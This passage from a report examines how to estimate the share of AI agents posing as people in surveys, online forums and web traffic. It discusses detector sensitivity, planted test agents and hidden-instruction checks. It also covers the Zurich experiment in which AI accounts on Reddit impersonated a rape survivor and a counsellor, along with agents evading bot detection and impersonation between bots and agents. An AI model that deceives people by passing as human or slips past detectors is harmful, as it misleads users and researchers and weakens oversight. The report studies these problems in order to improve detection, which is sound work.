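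A much bigger uncertainty is whether the planted agents resemble the real ones. Catching 80 real agents implies a total of 800 if the detector catches only 10 percent of them, but 100 if they are cruder than the planted agents and it catches 80 percent.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that detection rates depended heavily on the agent. They ran nine agents through the same survey 40 times each. One hidden instruction caught five of the agents on every run and never caught the other four. A record of attempts to paste text caught two agents on every run and never caught the other seven. Researchers who planted only one of these agents could have concluded that the hidden instruction's sensitivity was 100 percent or zero, and more runs with that agent would not have revealed the mistake.

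Every agent failed at least one check. But the researchers hadn't tuned the agents to pass, so these results probably overstate how well the checks would work against a determined operator.

Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors could recognise answers written entirely by a chatbot, but did little better than chance when an agent completed the survey in the role of a particular person. Combining four cues from all of a respondent's answers raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is chance. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Rilla and colleagues measured how far each agent's average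 answers were from the human average, and two groups can differ clearly on average even when individuals are hard to classify.

Researchers also need to update the agents they plant. If those in the two-period example had planted the same agent both times, the detector might have caught it 80 percent of the time in each period, and the wrong estimate of 1.5 percent would have seemed well supported. A better test would keep some old agents, to check whether the detector had changed, and add new ones each time.

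The test also has to be realistic. New accounts may look suspicious, so planted accounts need histories like those of other members. The staff who run the detector shouldn't know when the test is happening, or they may check accounts more carefully than usual.

Planting agents in a survey is fairly simple ethically, because other participants never see the agents' answers. The platform and the researcher must agree, and someone must remove the planted answers before anyone analyses the data. On a social network, planted agents talk to people, so there is a stronger case for asking those people's consent.

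### Thirty-four accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people ask others to argue against their opinions. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers were studying persuasion, not detection. Language models wrote the comments, but a researcher reviewed each one, so the accounts were not fully autonomous agents.

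The draft reports that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some users may have had suspicions and kept quiet because of the forum's Rule 3. When the moderators announced the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they had to explain that the rule would not prevent people from discussing the fake accounts in that thread.

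Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, which hid their posts from other users, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. This fits the moderators' list of 13 accounts that were still active.

If the filters are treated as an AI detector, their sensitivity was 62 percent (95 percent interval about 45 to 76 percent). But they may have reacted to something other than AI, such as the accounts' age or posting pattern. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company hadn't known about the experiment (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit had apparently hidden most of the accounts without learning what they were, so a count of known AI accounts from its records might have included none of the 34.

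*Social Media Bot Policies* (2024) describes an earlier test that covered only whether bots could log in and post AI-generated content on eight platforms, including Reddit, Facebook and X. The bots succeeded on all eight. That result can't be used to measure sensitivity because, as the Zurich case shows, a platform may let an account in and hide it later.

No one can use the 62 percent to correct newer counts either, because Reddit says it has since refined its automated tools (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, Research Live).

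The experiment had serious ethical problems. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. To personalise some arguments, the researchers had a language model infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. In the prompt, they falsely told the model that these users had given informed consent.

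The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert, director of a Cornell research lab on online communities, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

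The Zurich researchers argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made their study unfeasible. That argument would not justify secrecy about a test of a platform's detector, because such a test is blind as long as the people running the detector don't know which accounts are planted. Reddit, the moderators and the users could all agree to a test held during a stated period. The moderators said they would have refused the study, and researchers who get that answer should find another community.

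Asking users about AI agents changes what they notice, because people told to look for an AI are probably more likely to spot one than unsuspecting users are. Automated detectors don't have this problem. In the study described in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, for example, nearly 500 people took part in chats where the questioner knew that one of two partners was an AI.

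### A company tests its own detector

CloudResearch's *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research* reports a test from late 2025 with over 500 survey completions by AI agents and over 500 by humans. The company's Engage platform recorded how each respondent typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. A statistical model that combined these signals flagged every agent and fewer than 1 percent of the humans. The four attention checks were useless for detecting agents, since 91.6 percent of the agents and 88.4 percent of the humans passed them all.

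If the 500 agent runs were independent, a perfect score would imply a sensitivity of at least 99.4 percent. But CloudResearch doesn't say how many different agents produced those runs. It also doesn't describe a separate sample for testing the fitted model, and a model usually performs better on the data used to fit it than on new data. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that overlap between training and test data may similarly have inflated the accuracy figures of more than 98 percent for social media bot detectors.

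CloudResearch employs a "red team" that builds agents to beat its detector, and rewards the team when it succeeds. This is better than testing only commercial products. But the team can try only the methods its members think of, and if the detector catches every agent, that could mean either that the detector is excellent or that the team isn't good enough.

In *The “Existential Threat” of AI Agents to Survey Research*, Litman (2026) argues that capable agents are rare because they are hard to build. Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, says most agents stall partway through a survey unless the red team helps them a lot. But the agents that Rilla and colleagues tested finished their survey without human help. Three ran freely available models on the researchers' own hardware, so each survey cost only electricity. The survey was short, but the results make it harder to assume that cost and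 difficulty will keep agents rare.

### The Bot Olympics

CloudResearch has also started a contest that answers some of these objections. *The Bot Olympics* offers $50,000 to anyone who builds an agent that gets past the company's detection systems. Other companies can enter their detectors too. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) mix 500 verified humans with 500 runs of an attacker's agent in a live survey and assign the identification numbers. Neither the attackers nor the defenders know which respondents are human. MIT scores each detector on the share of agents it catches and the share of humans it flags, and is supposed to publish the results. The organisers plan a new round about every three months because agents that nobody can build now may become possible within a month.

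CloudResearch and MIT don't appear to have published any results by early December 2026, although CloudResearch said in mid-2026 that it expected the first ones within weeks. A July presentation by Paris (2026), also called *The Bot Olympics*, gave no detection rates, and one of its diagrams showed a sample of 200 instead of 1,000.

The blind design is a big improvement on a company evaluating its own detector, but the human participants are a weakness because they come from Connect, CloudResearch's own panel. CloudResearch vets Connect's members with Engage, then uses their data to improve Engage. People who behave unusually may already have left the panel, which would make CloudResearch's false positive rate lower than it would be elsewhere and could give CloudResearch an advantage over competing detectors.

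A test on 500 humans is also too small for estimating a very low prevalence. Even a detector that flagged none of them could have a false positive rate of 0.6 percent. If agents make up 0.1 percent of survey traffic, a detector with that rate would flag about six humans for every agent.

CloudResearch argues that an unclaimed prize would be strong evidence that undetectable AI survey fraud doesn't yet exist, and compares the contest to James Randi's million-dollar prize for proof of paranormal powers, which nobody ever won. But a person with a successful agent may prefer to use it. If an agent earns $1.50 per survey and costs 5 cents to run, as Westwood estimated, it would make more than the prize after about 34,500 surveys. That is less than one in 10,000 of the roughly 400 million surveys that CloudResearch's Sentry system screens each year. The operator would also have to pay for accounts,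 but entering the contest has a drawback too, because it would give defenders hundreds of examples of the agent's behaviour. A win would prove that such an agent exists, but wouldn't show how many are in use.

### Secret detectors and public ones

Robinson and Prolific have good reason to keep their detection methods secret. If a company publishes its detector, operators can privately test their agents against it, and any published sensitivity may soon be out of date. But outsiders can't audit a secret detector, as the dispute over Prolific's showed.

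Keeping detection methods secret probably hinders honest researchers more than operators of AI agents. An operator with many accounts can learn what gets caught by seeing which accounts the platform pays and which it bans, but a researcher who did this without permission would be breaking the platform's rules.

Some checks can still work after their method is published, because only a random choice has to stay secret. ICML's hidden instructions worked this way, with a published method and a different pair of phrases for each paper. A survey platform could publish a general description of 20 checks and give each participant four at random. An agent that always fails five of the 20 would be given at least one of those five 72 percent of the time. If the platform used the same four checks for everyone, an operator would have to prepare for only those four. But randomisation doesn't help against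 an agent that passes all 20.

A platform could also run a check in secret and never act on the results, so that operators get no feedback. If the checks that lead to bans start catching fewer agents while the secret check doesn't, the agents have probably adapted rather than left. But the platform would have to keep paying agents it had recognised, although it could remove their answers from the data.

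A company could also release a detector's code and test data after replacing it, so outsiders could check its old estimates. An estimate for 2026 would still be worth auditing in 2028. But delayed publication works only if the new detector doesn't rely on the same signals, and a company that keeps improving one system may never feel ready to publish.

Trusted outside testers who sign a confidentiality agreement can provide an answer sooner. For their results to be convincing, they should choose both the agents and the humans, keep secret which are which, and have the right to publish a bad result. They should also repeat the test regularly with new agents.

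Outsiders can sometimes find what a detector misses without access to it. Sehgal and colleagues found AI-assisted submissions in donated chat histories, and half of them involved restricted answers, such as ratings, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover.

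## What do traffic figures say about how widely agents are deployed?

Companies that deliver and protect websites see more activity than any survey company. One of them, Cloudflare, handles traffic for more than 20 percent of the web, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. But these companies mostly count requests, the messages a browser or program sends to a server to get a page, image or other file. One participant can send any number of requests, so the counts don't show how many participants there are.

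### How a network company classifies a request

Every request carries a line of text naming the software that sent it, such as Chrome or an AI company's agent, but the sender can write any name there. A network address is harder to fake. It often shows whether a request came from a data centre or a home connection, and some AI companies publish the addresses their software uses. A few agents attach a cryptographic signature. For other requests, the network company has to judge from behaviour, such as the speed and order of requests and how the browser responds to a hidden script.

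Cloudflare scores each request it evaluates from 1 to 99, and a low score means a bot probably sent the request. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, one part of the system looks for known malicious fingerprints, while a machine-learning model produces most scores between 2 and 99. A cookie links one user's requests, so the score can reflect a pattern rather than a single page load. Cloudflare's staff also approve a list of well-behaved bots by hand, according to *Bot Traffic Worldwide*.

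For Cloudflare's public statistics, *Bot classes* defines traffic with a score from 1 to 29 as bot and traffic with a score of 30 or more as human. An agent that passes as a person therefore adds to the human share. The published bot share includes only traffic that the detector flags, and nobody can correct it without knowing the detector's error rates.

Some requests also give the detector less usable evidence. *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that attackers can suppress or imitate the signals a browser sends, and that requests to mobile or server-side services may never run the hidden script.

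### What the 57 percent counts

Bots sent 57.2 percent of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in early June 2026, according to Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online says Cloudflare CEO* (2026). Weiss and colleagues, writing for Cloudflare, give the share only as more than half and describe it as "agent traffic" crossing a historic threshold, which is misleading because the bot total includes search engines, scrapers and every other program that fetches pages.

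TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025) reported that non-AI bots made half of page requests that year, more than people did, and that AI bots made another 4.2 percent on average. Either bots were already ahead of people before June 2026, or Cloudflare had changed how it classifies requests.

The 57 percent also covers only HTML, the files that contain the text and structure of web pages. Bots made 33.2 percent of all requests in the second quarter of 2026 and 35.5 percent in the third, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also used Cloudflare's data. When a person opens a page, the browser also fetches its images, fonts and scripts, while a crawler may fetch only the HTML. The 57 percent and 33.2 percent figures are consistent if each page a person opens causes about 2.7 times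 as many requests as each page a bot opens.

Neither share measures how many visitors are bots. Suppose 1,000 people each open 43 pages and 57 programs each open 1,000. The programs would account for 57 percent of page requests but about 5 percent of visitors. According to YugaTech, an agent can open up to 1,000 times as many pages as a person. At that rate, two agents would open twice as many pages as the 1,000 people combined.

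The choice of unit matters much more here than classification errors. If Cloudflare caught every bot but wrongly flagged 7 percent of human page requests, the true bot share would still be 54 percent. If it never flagged a human request but missed 10 percent of bot requests, the share would be 63 percent.

### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Cloudflare put AI crawlers, which mainly collect text, at only 21.8 percent of bot traffic in the first quarter of 2026. Weiss and colleagues report that 52 percent of requests from crawlers with a known purpose were for training AI models, and that over 36 percent came from crawlers that mix training with search or agent use. Training crawlers don't answer questionnaires, write reviews or hold accounts, so they aren't participants in any population these estimates cover.

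*Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites data from the security company HUMAN showing that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851 percent in a year, or about 80-fold, from a tiny base. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that, in HUMAN's data for 2025, such agents made up only 1.7 percent of AI-driven traffic, compared with 68 percent for training crawlers.

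By contrast, Akamai, another large network, saw agent activity fall in nearly every industry after the shopping season of late November 2025. Akamai and HUMAN have different customers, define agents differently and measured different periods, so both may be right about their own traffic.

DataDome, which sells protection against bots, has published the most detailed breakdown. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people sent 73.4 percent of requests to DataDome's customers' sites between July 2025 and June 2026, malicious bots 15.4 percent, harmless bots 9.9 percent and AI agents 1.25 percent. The "AI agents" category evidently includes crawlers, since DataDome counted 52.7 billion requests from agents and crawlers together. If those requests make up the 1.25 percent, the company saw about 4.2 trillion requests in the year.

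Agents that operate a browser are a very small part of this traffic. They sent 58.2 million requests to DataDome's customers in September 2026, according to *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). If total traffic that month was close to the earlier monthly average, that is about one request in 6,000. The figure includes only the agents that DataDome recognised.

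The number more than quadrupled in a month, from 12.5 million in August. Much of the increase came from Meta's personal agent Muse, which sent 19.5 million requests in its first nine days, but the total tripled even without Muse. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, which protects logins and payments, also saw a surge from Muse in September but found traffic from other agents broadly flat. The results may differ because Arkose counts sessions (whole visits) while DataDome counts requests, which would rise if agents opened more pages per visit. The two companies' customers may also attract different agents. Someone who saw only one of these reports could have drawn the wrong conclusion about agents in general.

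### Ten test bots on 21,491 websites

DataDome also tested how websites respond to bots by sending requests from ten kinds of bot to the home pages of heavily visited sites in 15 industries in June 2026. After it dropped the sites it couldn't reach, 21,491 remained. Rijo reports that 65.3 percent neither blocked nor challenged any of the ten bots, and 2.4 percent stopped all ten. According to DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026), 5.5 percent stopped every basic bot, and 3.1 percent stopped every bot that used a real browser.

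DataDome describes the 65.3 percent as "completely unprotected", which the test doesn't establish. Many sites want search engines and AI assistants to read their home page, and may check visitors only when they log in or pay. A site can also recognise a bot and let it in. The test therefore doesn't measure detectors' sensitivity or how many bots or agents visit these sites.

The trend in DataDome's results is also hard to interpret. The share of sites that stopped every bot fell from 8.4 percent in 2024 to 2.8 percent in 2025 and 2.4 percent in 2026, but the 2026 test added more advanced bots and more bots posing as AI agents. Adding bots can lower the share of sites that stop them all but can't raise it. DataDome could fix this by reporting results for the same sites and the same bots every year.

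DataDome's figure for automated traffic on its customers' sites is 26.5 percent, far below Cloudflare's 57 percent. DataDome calls its figure a conservative lower bound because about 60 percent of those customers use another company's basic filter first, and Rijo gives this as part of the reason for the gap. But Cloudflare's 57 percent counts only requests for web pages. Its figure for all requests was about 33 percent, so most of the gap probably comes from that choice.

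These companies have the best view of the traffic, and they also have a commercial interest in what they report about it. Cloudflare sells tools that let publishers block AI crawlers or charge them for access. DataDome uses its report to invite readers to test their own site and book a demonstration. Arkose's finding that 77.4 percent of agent sessions were legitimate sounds less alarming, but it suits a company whose product separates good agents from bad ones. None of these interests would lead all the companies to the same number, and their figures differ at least as much because of what each company counts.

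### Impostors in both directions

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that every visit was a failed attempt to sign in. The security company Cequence identified the source as a program trying stolen passwords. These fake visits outnumbered the genuine agent visits across all five industries that Cequence monitored that week, combined, by about one and a half to one. A researcher who trusted the names would have counted roughly 690,000 agent visits in total, of which 60 percent were fake.

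False names are also common enough to distort trends. DataDome found that, among requests labeled as coming from assistants acting for a user, the share that were fake rose from about 1.4 percent in February 2026 to 5.6 percent in July. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* reports that one attacker posed as 32 different AI bots, so a list of names seen on a site can't show how many operators are active.

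Cequence also found a genuine agent that looked like a person. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new traffic appeared on a telephone company's website. Over three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors presented themselves as an ordinary desktop browser. They signed in, passed the second security check, read bills and put phones in shopping carts.

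When the browser was updated, this traffic switched almost entirely to the new version within 48 hours, while the telephone company's customers took about two weeks. This is good evidence that one operator was updating a large set of browsers in the cloud, which no single request would have revealed. This clue would be missing if each agent ran on its user's own computer and updated when that computer did.

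Muse is likewise easier to recognise because it runs in the cloud. It identifies itself as Chrome, according to Lagonsin, but 99.3 percent of the Muse requests that DataDome sampled came from cloud networks rather than home connections.

Cequence reports that it blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a consumer brand in 31 days. About 82 percent of them had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection, which therefore had a sensitivity of about 18 percent for that attack. Cequence sells the behavioural analysis that caught the rest and chose which case to publish, so the figure can't be treated as typical. It also concerns password attacks rather than AI agents that take part in a community.

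### Signed identities

Websites can use cryptographic signatures to detect false names. The company that runs an agent signs part of each request with a secret key and publishes a matching key that any website can use to check the signature. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* to sign its requests.

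Most agents still don't identify themselves. According to Lagonsin, 97.7 percent of the legitimate agent sessions that Arkose recorded between July and September 2026 had no verified identity. The true share is probably higher, because Arkose could count unidentified sessions only when it recognised them as agents by other means.

Sources differ on which agents disclose their identity. An Arkose press release on Business Wire lists ChatGPT's agent mode among legitimate agents that "offer no self-disclosure", which conflicts with the *Index*. The two may describe different versions or products, since an agent running in OpenAI's cloud may send different information from one running in a user's browser.

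Researchers can't get the total number of agent sessions by multiplying the signed ones by 43. Suppose a website has 1,000 agent sessions a month, of which 20 are signed. If the company that runs another 300 starts signing them, the signed total rises from 20 to 320 with no increase in agents, and the multiplier falls from 50 to about 3.

A site can easily count the agents that declare themselves with signatures, but the unsigned sessions still include people, scripted bots and undeclared agents. As signing spreads, a growing proportion of the undeclared agents will have operators with a reason to hide, because the other agents will have signed. A researcher would still need the methods from the earlier sections to estimate how many undeclared agents there are.

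Signed agents could help with that work. A researcher could hide their signatures from a detector that relies on behaviour and see how many of the agents it flags. Like planted agents, they provide ground truth, and the site doesn't have to plant them. But they aren't trying to pass as people, so the result would probably overstate the detector's sensitivity to agents that are.

### Counting from the inside

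A company that runs an agent has usage data that websites lack. DataDome counted 27.4 million requests to its customers' sites from ChatGPT's cloud browser in September. That is about 1.4 million tasks if each took 20 requests on those sites, or 137,000 if each took 200. OpenAI could count the tasks directly, along with the accounts that started them. Its records would also include agents that websites mistook for people.

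Even complete records from OpenAI would leave out agents that use other companies' models or freely available models on private hardware, as three of the agents tested by Rilla and colleagues did. Providers also find it harder to tell what agents are doing when customers build their own. They see the text that goes into and out of the model, but may not know whether the agent used it to fill in a paid survey or to test the customer's own website. Total users are a poor substitute for a count of agents. Hello Partner reports that ChatGPT's app has 1 billion monthly users, but this is mostly evidence of how many people talk to a chatbot.

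Online services that agents use openly also have internal counts of agent activity. Osmonbekov reports that agents issued 70 percent of the commands for retrieving data from the payments company Stripe. At Alpaca, which provides software connections for trading, agents' share of monthly calls apparently rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30 percent in early 2026. These services were built for programs, so agents don't need to pose as people there. The figures suggest that developers have adopted agents quickly, but they can't be used to estimate the share of agents in a survey panel or a forum.

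Public code repositories, where programmers share their work, also contain traces of agents. Some coding agents list themselves as co-authors of the changes they make, so researchers can search for those names and count the changes. This count misses private repositories, agents whose users have turned the label off, and code that a person copied from a chatbot. It also depends on developers' habits as much as counts of web requests do, because a developer can submit the same work as one large change or fifty small ones.

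| Count | 2026 figure | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Page requests, Hello Partner | 57% from bots | Bots that pass as human, and how many visitors sent the requests |
| Browser-agent requests, Abu-Fadel | 58.2 million in September | Unrecognised agents, and sites that aren't DataDome customers |
| Agent sessions, Lagonsin | 97.7% of legitimate ones without verified identity | Unrecognised agents |
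| ChatGPT app users, Hello Partner | 1 billion a month | Whether they run agents, and users of other models |
| Data commands at Stripe, Osmonbekov | 70% from agents | Agents that use ordinary websites |

Combining AI developers' counts with outside counts would be more useful than either alone. If OpenAI told a survey platform the number of tasks in which its agents opened the platform's questionnaires in a given month, the platform could compare that total with the number it had flagged. Neither side would need to publish its detector or its customers' names. The comparison would measure the platform's sensitivity to OpenAI's agents in real use, but not to other agents.

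### A series that could show a trend

None of the published traffic series was designed to show whether hidden agents are becoming more common. Cloudflare's series changes whenever the company retrains the model that scores traffic. Cloudflare used to release fixed versions months or years apart, so an analyst could have marked the dates when the model changed, but it now retrains more often and warns customers that scores can shift. DataDome's data come from its customers, and that group changes each year as companies join and leave.

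A better series would use a fixed population and unit, such as all completed questionnaires from one panel's American members. If the panel changed how it recruits people, the researchers would report old and new members separately. In each round they would draw a random sample of questionnaires, including ones that no detector had flagged, and examine them closely, for instance by inviting the respondents to a video interview. They would also plant current agents in the panel to measure the detector's sensitivity again. They would keep the recordings from every round so they could run each new detector on the old data.

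The example below shows why they would need both the old recordings and the new sensitivity tests. In the example, the panel replaces its detector between two quarters, and neither detector flags any humans.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector in use at the time | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Flagged by the new detector | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| New detector's sensitivity to agents planted that quarter | 90% | 60% |
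| Estimated prevalence | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Prevalence rose by two-thirds after correcting for both the better detector and the second quarter's agents being harder to catch. In the original figures, it doubles. Running the new detector on the old recordings makes it look almost flat, because the new detector catches more of the first quarter's agents than the old one did. To calculate the 90 percent, the researchers must have kept the recordings of the first quarter's planted agents as well as those of the real participants.

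With 10,000 questionnaires and 200 independent runs by planted agents in each quarter, the 95 percent interval for the increase would run from 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points. With 1,000 questionnaires, it would run from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 3.1, so the researchers couldn't tell whether prevalence had changed. Both intervals depend on the planted agents resembling the real ones, which is why the close examination of unflagged questionnaires matters. If the researchers kept finding agents there unlike any they had planted, they would know their estimates were too low.

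The panel can use a new detector to re-score saved typing rhythms or browser details, but it can't go back and ask last year's participants a new question. Storing such detailed records for years also creates a privacy risk and would require members' consent. As a practical compromise, the panel could keep full recordings for a random sample of a few thousand questionnaires per quarter, and run the old and new detectors side by side for at least one quarter whenever it switches.
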